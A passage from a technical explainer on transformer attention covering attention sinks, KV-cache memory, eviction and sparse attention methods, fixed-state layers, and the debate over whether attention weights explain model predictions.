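Sinks could matter more in longer texts, where useful tokens already share the attention with many others. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model from Qiu and colleagues scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues set out to test whether such remedies still work at a million tokens, but they have not yet run a test at that length. Their experiments used models of about one million parameters, trained on 96 tokens and tested on up to 768. Adding an output gate reduced attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, much less than the variation between training runs. They call the result inconclusive because their gates never learned to close. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 for Qiu and colleagues. The gate did reduce the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2.

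The experiments also show why sinks are hard to compare across text lengths. As the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the ungated model's attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. But it rose from about 30 times to about 97 times what the token would receive if attention were spread equally.

Rizwan and colleagues plan to test Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing KV cache and assigns no softmax weights. Sinks in the usual sense can therefore form only in the other 24 layers, which have output gates. They will count the sink as resolved if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention in those layers at every context length they test.

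## Ignoring a token and deleting it from memory

A low attention weight affects only one query. In "Cats red dog", the verb gives "red" a weight of 0.024, but a later position whose query matches colour words can still give it nearly all the weight, because the key and value for "red" remain in memory. If the model deletes them, no later query can attend to the word.

*Cache What Lasts* (2025) expresses deletion with a switch, written here as $m_{ij}$, that is 1 while position $i$ can read token $j$ and 0 afterwards:

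$$a_{ij}=\frac{m_{ij}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r\le i}m_{ir}\,e^{s_{ir}}},\qquad m_{i+1,j}\le m_{ij},\qquad \sum_j m_{ij}\le B$$

The first inequality means that a switch never returns to 1, whereas an attention weight can rise again at any query. The second inequality limits the memory to $B$ tokens.

### The size of the KV cache

The KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens, grows with the text. In an ordinary design, each token takes up

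$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{sets of keys and values per layer}\times d_h\times\text{bytes per number}$$

A model with 40 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers needs 163,840 bytes of memory per token. A million tokens take 164 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of two Nvidia H100 processors.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, also has 40 layers but needs only 890 bytes per token. The settings in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) account for the figure:

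| Part of the cache | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that serves as both key and value | 512 four-bit numbers + 32 scaling bytes | 288 bytes |
| Search key for finding the entry | 128 four-bit numbers + 4 scaling bytes | 68 bytes |
| Entries per token | 3 layers × ½ + 1 layer × 1 | 2.5 |
| Total per token | 2.5 × (288 + 68) | 890 bytes |

Only four layers create these entries, and later layers reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry. The entries for a million tokens take up 0.89 gigabytes, and a window of the 128 most recent tokens in each layer adds a few megabytes. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much memory per token.

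Cache size also limits how many users a machine can serve at once. In tests for *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), memory limited one machine to six simultaneous requests at 128,000 tokens and two at 195,000.

The main ways of saving memory or reading time discard different things at different moments:

| Method | What it discards | When the choice happens |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Differences between the keys and values of grouped heads | In design and training |
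| Multi-head latent attention | Whatever lies outside one small subspace per layer | In design and training |
| Low-rank corrections | Differences between heads outside a few directions | In design and training |
| Eviction | A token's whole key and value | During use, before later queries exist |
| Top-k or block-sparse attention | Nothing from memory, but one query's access to most tokens | At each query |
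| Fixed-size state | Parts of what the state held before | At each new token |

### Sharing between heads

Under grouped-query attention, heads that share keys and values can still attend to different tokens because each head has its own queries. However, they match those queries against the same $d_h$-dimensional keys and draw content from the same $d_h$-dimensional values. In multi-query attention, the extreme case, all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

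Multi-head latent attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses, stores one short vector $c_j$ per token and layer. Each head derives its own keys and values from it:

$$c_j=W_D\,x_j,\qquad k_j^{(h)}=U_K^{(h)}c_j,\qquad v_j^{(h)}=U_V^{(h)}c_j$$

A head can compute attention scores directly from the compressed vectors $c_j$ without rebuilding its keys, because $q\cdot(U_K c_j)=(U_K^\top q)\cdot c_j$. Heads can differ more from one another than under grouped-query attention, but every head in that layer loses any information in the null space of the compression matrix $W_D$.

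Low-rank key-value attention stores one shared key for the layer and a short correction for each head. In O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, the key is

$$k_j^{(h)}=W_{\text{shared}}\,x_j+B_h\,(U_h^\top x_j)$$

where $U_h^\top x_j$ has only $r$ numbers. Values have the same form. If all heads match on "noun" and one also matches on "colour", the shared key can cover nouns and a correction of one number can add colour. With $H$ heads, the cache is $1/H+r/d_h$ of its full size, which is 45% for 32 heads of dimension 128 and $r=54$.

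O'Neill and colleagues trained models with each design on texts of 2,048 tokens:

| Keys and values | Cache, 2.5 billion parameters | Loss | Cache, 6.3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for every head | 100% | 2.389 | 100% | 2.319 |
| Shared with low-rank corrections | 48% | 2.376 | 45% | 2.288 |
| Grouped-query | 33% | 2.397 | 6% | 2.354 |
| Multi-head latent | 8.3% | 2.392 | 12.5% | 2.377 |
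| One set for all heads | 6% | 2.408 | 3% | 2.304 |

Low-rank corrections did best at both sizes. But a single shared set was the worst design in the smaller model and beat separate heads in the larger one, which suggests that some of these gaps come from chance or tuning. Losses on such short texts are also weak evidence of how well a model can find a fact in a long document.

The memory saving is less certain for models with rotary position encoding. O'Neill and colleagues write that a model can rotate the $r$ stored numbers and then multiply by $B_h$. This generally gives a different key, because the rotation should act on the $d_h$ coordinates of the finished key. Their training runs built the full keys, so the problem affects the compact cache but not the losses. Multi-head latent attention avoids the problem by rotating only part of the key.

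### Evicting tokens by past attention

All these designs keep something from every token. Eviction removes whole tokens, usually from an already trained model. One early method, H2O (Heavy-Hitter Oracle), assumes that tokens that have received much attention will continue to do so. *SelKV* (2026) describes it as a procedure that runs at every generated token. With a budget of $B$ tokens, it works as follows:

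1. Add the new token's key and value to the cache.
2. Compute the new token's attention weights, and add each weight to the running total of the token that receives it.
3. If the cache holds more than $B$ tokens, protect the most recent ones and delete the token with the lowest total among the rest.

*Loki* reports that H2O's developers recommend reserving half the cache budget for recent tokens. SnapKV, another common method, chooses which tokens to keep only once, after the model has read the prompt. It scores each token by the attention it receives from the last few queries, smooths the scores over neighbouring positions and keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

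Both methods can delete a token that a later query needs. Suppose three verbs follow "Cats red dog", and each verb's query gives nouns a score of 3 and other words 0. A last query then gives colour words a score of 6 and other words 0. For simplicity, assume the cache has room for two of the three words, and ignore the later tokens' own keys.

| | Cats | red | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight from the three verbs | 1.46 | 0.07 | 1.46 |
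| Weight from the last query, full cache | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Weight from the last query, after eviction | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

"Red" has the lowest total, so H2O deletes it before the only query it is relevant to. The remaining weights still sum to 1, so the head outputs an average of two irrelevant values, and the weights don't show that the best match is missing.

*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves that if a deterministic method chooses tokens without using their values, no calculation on the surviving cache can reliably detect such an error. The proof changes the value of a deleted token. In the example, changing the value of "red" from 1 to 1,000 greatly changes the correct output but leaves every surviving key, value and score as it was, so any estimate of the error from the cache must be the same in both cases. *A Probabilistic Interpretation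 of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) shows that finding the best tokens to keep is NP-complete even with full information, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Eviction often works anyway, because attention copies information between tokens. If a head in an earlier layer has copied the colour from "red" to "dog", the last query can still retrieve it from "dog" after "red" is deleted. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes relevance from redundancy. A token is safe to delete if the rest of the cache can supply its information, regardless of how much attention it has received. Passwords and similar isolated facts may exist only in their original entries, so deleting those entries could lose them.

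*AvoKV-E* (2026) measures the damage from deletion directly. The experiment removed each of 892 cache entries in turn from five solutions to mathematics problems and compared the model's next eight predictions with those from the full cache. Recent attention failed to identify a group of entries whose removal did much damage. Because the test covers only eight predictions, an entry that the model first needed nine steps later would appear harmless.

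### Learning what to delete

Gu and colleagues trained a small network to give each token a retention score $g_j$, which depends on the token's state but not on later queries. During training, the score is added to the token's attention score:

$$a_{ij}\propto\exp(s_{ij}+g_j)$$

During use, the tokens with the highest retention scores stay in the cache. The first version failed because training drove all the retention scores towards the same number, which gave no ranking. The rest of the model was frozen and worked best with ordinary attention, and equal retention scores restored ordinary attention because adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output.

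Three changes repaired the method. First, the model always kept the first tokens and a recent window, while the other tokens shared a fixed total too small to restore ordinary attention. Second, the network learned to match the full model's predictions instead of the actual next token, so training no longer penalized it for errors that the full model also makes. Third, heads that spread their attention widely got more room in the cache.

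| Version (Qwen3-0.6B, 2,048 of 8,192 entries kept) | RULER score |
|---|---|
| First version | 4.33 |
| With a fixed total for the other tokens | 44.86 |
| Trained to match the full model | 58.86 |
| With a separate budget for each head | 67.60 |
| Full cache | 70.01 |

RULER is a set of artificial long-text tasks, many of which require finding planted facts. The last gain warrants some caution because Gu and colleagues set the head budgets from the last query of the prompt. If the prompt ends with the question, the budgets may suit that question better than later questions.

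The final system also groups the deleted entries and keeps an average key and value for each group. These averages share attention weight with the surviving tokens and restore part of what deletion removed. An average can replace many similar tokens but can't reproduce a specific password.

### Retrieval scores and the averages that hide failures

Eviction looks much better when measured by perplexity than by retrieval. *vToken* (2026) notes that H2O reported up to 50% less cache with a limited increase in perplexity. Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so losing one fact barely changes it. If the loss on a ten-token answer rises from 0.1 to 10 nats per token in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0099 nats and perplexity by about 1%, even though the model is now very unlikely to produce the answer.

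The retrieval results below come from Gu and colleagues, for the Qwen models, and from *CompilerKV* (2026), for Mistral.

| Model and RULER length | Method | Cache kept | Full-cache score | Score after eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | Learned scores of Gu and colleagues | 25% | 93.86 | 90.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K | TrimKV | 50% | 92.41 | 86.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K | SnapKV | 50% | 92.41 | 54.24 |
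| Qwen3-4B, 8K | SnapKV | 25% | 92.41 | 30.85 |
| Mistral-7B, 16K | SnapKV | 3% | 95.0 | 75.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 16K | H2O | 3% | 95.0 | 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B, 16K | First tokens and recent window | 3% | 95.0 | 15.0 |

SnapKV's results vary widely between papers. It scores 75.6 on Mistral-7B with 3% of the cache, but in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) it scores 28.8 on Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of the cache, on texts of the same length. The models differ, and the test procedures may too. SnapKV has a large advantage if the question is already in the prompt when it selects which entries to keep. Its score also drops as texts get longer, from 54.9 at 4,000 tokens to 37.1 at 16,000 on Qwen3-8B with 90% of the entries deleted.

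TrimKV, the learned method from *Cache What Lasts*, loses only 6 points on average in the table, but on one RULER task, which requires finding one identifier among many similar ones, it falls from 99.80 to 42.40. In such a task, nothing marks the right identifier as important until the question appears.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that when a prompt contains several instructions, eviction methods remove more cache entries from some than from others, so a model may follow one instruction but not another. Simple changes, such as evicting evenly from each instruction, greatly reduced the damage. The tests covered only Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

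During long reasoning, eviction can also make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. *EpiKV* (2026) counts these unending solutions separately from wrong answers and finds that they account for the extra errors under eviction. In one case, the model reached the right answer, restated it hundreds of times and then wrote the digit 2 until the limit.

### Keeping everything and reading little

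Top-k attention avoids deletion by keeping all tokens and selecting a new small set of them for each query. In the failed example, it would skip "red" for the three verbs and attend to it for the last query. The drawback is memory use, since the cache still grows with the text.

Singhania and colleagues built a version called Loki that needs no retraining. They found that about 80 of a key's 128 dimensions usually contain 90% of its variance. Loki roughly scores all tokens using a quarter to a half of the dimensions, then computes exact attention over the highest-scoring 12.5% to 25% of tokens. One setting made attention up to 45% faster but reduced accuracy by an average of 6.8% across eight models and six benchmarks.

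Recent models learn the selection during training. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 models use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small network called an indexer chooses what each query reads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines it with compression. In the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a layer of this kind processes a new token $t$ in four steps:

1. Merge each completed group of four tokens into one entry $C_s$ of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. The entry is a weighted average over that group and the previous one, with learned weights for each coordinate.
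2. Compute 64 short search queries $q_{t,h}$ and compare them with a search key $K_s$ for every entry:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h=1}^{64}w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot K_s)$$

3. Select the 512 entries with the highest scores $I_{t,s}$.
4. Apply softmax attention to these entries and to the 128 most recent tokens, which stay uncompressed.

In a text of a million tokens, the layer reads 512 of 250,000 entries for each query, or about 0.2%. It can read a different 512 for the next query, but it can't undo the merging in step 1. The model alternates these layers with others that merge 128 tokens into one entry and read every entry.

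An indexer cannot learn from the selection alone, because a small change in a score usually leaves the set of chosen tokens unchanged. *IndexCache* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 solves this. The indexer first learns to imitate the full attention weights while the rest of the model is frozen. The whole model then trains with sparse attention, reading 2,048 tokens per query, while the indexer keeps imitating the main attention.

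The indexer still has to score every entry, and *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that this search takes most of the decoding time for long texts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash limits the search in the second half of the network. The first indexer in that half scores every position, divides the positions into blocks of 8 and ranks each block by its best score. Later indexers search only the 2,048 highest-ranked blocks, or 16,384 positions. Choosing whole blocks is the idea behind block-sparse attention. If the first indexer misses a token, later indexers can't select it for that query, but the first indexer searches the full text again for the next query.

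A fixed limit on how many entries a layer can read is a problem when the answer depends on more entries than that. This can happen when counting every mention of a name in a million tokens, unless earlier layers have already combined the mentions. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash also has more parameters (552 billion versus 284 billion) and was trained on more tokens (45 trillion versus 32 trillion), so the comparison doesn't show how the smaller cache affected performance.

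### Layers with a fixed-size state

Linear attention adds each key and value to one matrix, $S_t$, whose size never changes. Rizwan and colleagues write the update, apart from an output gate, as

$$S_t=\text{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The numbers in $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and make older content fade. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one of them retrieves its value exactly. But at most $d_k$ keys with $d_k$ coordinates can be perpendicular to each other, so any further keys interfere with retrieval.

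For example, a state without fading stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1), so it is the vector (5, 7). Adding the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (6.2, 8.6). The first key now retrieves 6.2 instead of 5, and the new key retrieves 10.6 instead of 2.

Kimi Delta Attention, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, corrects the new entry. It first computes what the state already returns for the new key, here 8.6, and writes only the difference between the new value and that result, 2 − 8.6 = −6.6. The state becomes (1.04, 1.72), and the new key retrieves 2. But the first key now retrieves 1.04, so correcting the new entry has distorted the old one.

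Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no update rule can make a fixed-size state copy arbitrarily long text. The proof compares the number of states with the number of texts, like the earlier argument about collisions in finite precision. Everything the model writes after reading the text depends only on its state, so a state of $b$ bits allows at most $2^b$ different copies. If all $D^L$ texts of length $L$ from a vocabulary of $D$ tokens are equally likely,

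$$P(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 such tokens. For each token beyond that, the maximum probability of a perfect copy falls by a factor of 50,000. The argument also applies to eviction with a fixed budget, because the cache size is fixed, but not to top-k attention, whose cache grows.

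Storage capacity seldom limits a modern fixed-state model at ordinary text lengths. A single head with a 128 × 128 state of 16-bit numbers has room for about 15,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, and a model has many such heads. Learning to store text in a form the model can retrieve is harder. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and Mamba, a fixed-state design, needed 100 times as many examples as transformers did. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately on longer strings, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

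Transformers can copy as induction heads do, but by matching the last $n$ tokens instead of only the current one. This method fails only if a sequence of $n$ tokens repeats. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that any eight-letter sequence repeats is below 5 in a million.

This weakness did not show up in perplexity either. Among models already trained on ordinary text, Mamba had lower perplexity than Pythia, a family of transformers, but was much worse at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

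Many newer models therefore mix the two designs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention, so its cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer. The full-attention layers keep a separate key and value for every token, so the copying limit does not apply to the model as a whole. In experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points compared with Gated DeltaNet, another fixed-state layer. Those experiments compare two fixed-state layers, so they do not measure what a model loses by giving up full attention in three quarters of its layers.

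## Whether attention weights show what the model used

Researchers often explain a model's prediction by showing which tokens received the most attention. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) notes that numerous studies treat attention weights as a measure of one token's influence on another, and that many visual tools encourage this reading. The inference rests on two premises:

1. A token with a high weight supplied much of the information in the head's output.
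2. The information in the head's output affected the prediction.

Neither premise holds in general. Attention sinks are the clearest exception to the first, because they receive much of the attention weight but contribute almost nothing to the output.

### Different weights, same output

In "Cats red dog", the toy head gives weights of 0.488, 0.024 and 0.488. Swapping the weights on "red" and "dog" leaves the head's output at 0.488, because both words have a value of 0. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which of the two words had the larger weight.

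Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in any head that reads enough tokens. Let $t_j=W_OW_Vx_j$ be the transformed value of token $j$, the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it gave that token all its weight. Stacking these vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$ gives the head's output at one position as

$$h^\top=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,t_j^\top=a^\top T$$

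A change $\delta$ in the weights leaves the output alone whenever $\delta^\top T=0$. The set of all such changes is the left null space of $T$. The rank of $T$ is at most the head dimension $d_h$, so this space has at least $n-d_h$ dimensions. The new weights must also sum to 1, which means that the changes must sum to 0. This extra condition removes at most one dimension and leaves at least

$$n-d_h-1$$

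The weights must also stay positive. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight above zero. The toy head has three tokens and a head dimension of 1, which leaves one direction, (0, 1, −1). A step of 0.464 along it swaps the second and third weights. A head of dimension 128 that attends to 2,048 tokens has at least 1,919 such directions.

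The theorem does not establish how far the alternatives are from the original weights. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, changing the weights in most directions would soon make some tiny weight negative. Large changes are then possible only if that token's transformed value is close to a weighted average of the others'.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) also objected, in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, that the proof considers only the values, not whether queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. The toy head, for example, could not produce the swapped weights, since "Cats" and "dog" have the same key and receive equal weight from every query. A different head could produce them if its key used the plural and colour coordinates instead of the noun coordinate. "Cats" and "red" would then have keys of 1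 and "dog" a key of 0, which gives exactly the swapped weights.

To test how often the objection applies, Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each, all giving the same head output. Every table required scores of a higher rank than keys of 64 coordinates allow. However, random alternatives are unlikely to have low rank, so the test does not rule out alternatives that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights are not unique in general. To make them unique, they widened the values to 512 coordinates, and accuracy on ten classification tasks did not fall. In practice, the weights were unique only for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, because the token vectors in longer reviews were not all linearly independent.

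### Effective attention and its repair

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They compute effective attention by subtracting from $a$ its projection onto the left null space of $T$. All weight patterns that give the same output then have the same effective attention.

In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaked strongly at the separator token. This peak disappeared in effective attention, so it did not affect those heads' outputs.

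The drawback is that effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares. For example, if two tokens have values of 3 and −1 and equal attention weights, their effective weights are 0.3 and −0.1. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) tries to fix this with "efficient attention", which adds a column of ones to $T$ before finding the null space so that the projection preserves the sum of the weights as well as the output.

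| Version | Cats | red | dog | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.488 |
| Swapped weights | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.488 |
| Effective attention | 0.488 | 0 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Efficient attention | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.488 |

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a probability distribution. The claim is false. With values of 0, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives 0.66, 0.41 and −0.07. These numbers sum to 1 and give the same output of 0.2, but one is negative. Efficient attention also assigns 0.256 each to "red" and "dog", which contribute nothing, whereas effective attention assigns them 0.

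### Weight, length and direction

A simpler correction multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by

$$\|a_j\,t_j\|=a_j\,\|t_j\|$$

On this measure "Cats" contributes 0.488 and "dog" contributes 0, although their weights are equal.

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For separator tokens, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended most to these tokens tended to take the shortest vectors from them. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, and hardly at all by lowering their attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed value, but only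 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, the measure matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

Length leaves out direction. If one token adds 3 along some direction and another adds −2, they contribute 3 and 2 by length, but the output is only 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the output $h$:

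$$c_j=\frac{h\cdot(a_j t_j)}{\|h\|^2}=a_j\,\frac{\|t_j\|}{\|h\|}\cos(h,t_j)$$

These numbers always sum to 1, and a negative number marks a token that opposes the output. In the example they are 3 and −2.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by ranking tokens with each one, setting the transformed values of the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer, and recording the change in perplexity. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web text. Attention weights alone were worst at identifying important tokens, weight times length was better, and contribution weights were best at every removal rate. The main comparison left sink tokens in place because removing them damages a model for other reasons.

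A token with a contribution weight of zero can still affect the output. Suppose two tokens add (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the output is (0, 1). The first vector is perpendicular to the output, so its contribution weight is 0, but without it the output would be (−1, 1).

All these measures also leave out the effect a token has through its key. For example, replacing "dog" with "the" nearly doubled the toy head's output. The removal experiment could not detect such effects within a layer, because setting a value to zero doesn't change that layer's attention weights.

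### What a position holds after several layers

Even an accurate measure of contribution only shows how much each position contributed, and a position can hold information from several words. In the first layer, the state at "dog" contains only that word and perhaps its position. By the tenth layer, earlier heads may have added other information, such as the colour from "red", and a head that attends to "dog" may be using any of it.

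Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each state in BERT comes from the word at its own position. They computed how strongly the state responds to a small change in each input embedding, then divided each response by the total over all inputs.

| BERT layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
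| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The original word can still usually be identified from the state. A learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest input embedding recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer's states, though the search covered only the tokens of the same text, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. A heatmap that labels each position with its original word is therefore usually right about which word is there, but it leaves out most of what else affects the state.

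### The dispute over explanation

The second premise fails when later layers do not use a head's output, or when another head cancels it. Researchers have mostly tested this premise by changing the attention weights and observing the prediction. The best-known experiments used older models, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer averages its states to make a prediction.

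Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and textual inference.

For the first, they compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Mixing would produce this difference, because a recurrent network's state at one word also contains information about the others. In the recurrent models, attention agreed about as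 weakly with a ranking of words by the effect of deleting each one.

For the second, they kept a trained model's states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. For many texts, the weights they found were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but moving its attention to "was" gave essentially the same prediction. The exception was patient records that the model classified as diabetic. A few decisive words identify these cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

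Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number allows many such alternatives, and finding one does not show that the original weights are a false explanation.

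"Attention is not not Explanation" trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. It also used attention weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. It reports results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
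|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

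The second row shows that some tasks barely need attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two such tasks, both on news, because there is little point in asking whether attention explains a prediction that does not depend on it. The third row supports Jain and Wallace. On full reviews, the divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.615 out of a possible 0.693, yet the model with the altered weights classified the reviews just as well.

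Wiegreffe and Pinter put more emphasis on the last two rows. The ordinary weights helped a network that hadn't produced them, so they pick out informative words. The altered weights also did better than equal weights on the two medical tasks, but much worse on the two review tasks. The poor results on reviews don't prove that the altered weights misrepresent what their own model used, because a recurrent network can carry the information in "waste" to the position of "was" and use it there, while the word-by-word network has only "was" at that position.

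The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that very different attention weights can give the same prediction in some classification tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether the explanation has to be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, or faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the prediction. Their own results are a reason for caution about treating the weights as a faithful explanation.

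### What later work found

The results on altered weights do not extend to every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with different weights for question answering and textual inference, but the method did not work. These tasks may leave a model less freedom to vary its weights, since the answer often depends on a particular word. However, Brunner and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and colleagues in which models with self-attention, the kind that transformers use, could also learn to produce misleading weights with very little loss of accuracy.

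A 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, concludes that attention weights alone are not enough evidence of causal importance and that researchers need to change or remove heads to establish it. Recent work on language models often combines attention weights with such interventions. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying its attention weight, the length of its value vector, and the change in the prediction when the researchers transfer the head's output from one prompt to another. A head with no effect on the answer therefore adds nothing to a token's score, even if it gives that token a large attention weight.

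Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removal experiments to learn which heads' weights are informative. They define a source's influence as the drop in the probability of the model's response when they delete that source, which may be a word or a sentence, from the prompt. Averaging attention over all heads predicts this influence unreliably. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ its own coefficient:

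$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total attention weight on the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the response tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of sources from training examples, recorded the effect on the response, and fitted the coefficients to predict that effect. For a new prompt, the method needs only the attention weights the model has already computed.

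In one AT2 example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, has to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over heads mixes these patterns, but learned coefficients can favour the useful one. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every new prompt, with far less computation. Using it to remove unimportant passages also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. The causal evidence comes from the deletions during fitting, and the attention weights are used to predict the effects of further deletions with little computation.

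### What the weights establish

An attention weight is an exact record of one step in the computation. The ratio of two weights gives the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{a_i}{a_j}=s_i-s_j$$

In the toy example, weights of 0.488 and 0.024 show that "Cats" scored 3 more than "red". The weights therefore show which keys matched the query better and by how much, regardless of what happens to the values afterwards.

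Low weights support a firmer conclusion than high ones. Through a given head, token $j$ adds a vector of length at most $a_j\|t_j\|$, where $a_j$ is its attention weight and $t_j$ is its transformed value. If the weight is 0.001 and no transformed value is longer than 5, the token adds at most 0.005, which rules out a large direct transfer through that head at that position. Its information may still arrive through another head, or through another token that received it in an earlier layer.

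Comparing a head's weights across many texts narrows down what it responds to better than looking at one text. On "Cats red dog", the toy head, which attends to nouns, and the alternative head, which attends to plurals and colours, both give "Cats" a weight of 0.488 and output 0.488. On "Cats the dog", the toy head still gives "Cats" 0.488, but the alternative head gives it 0.909. However, words usually differ in several features at once, and separating those features requires intervening on them directly.

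## Explaining a selection by the features behind it

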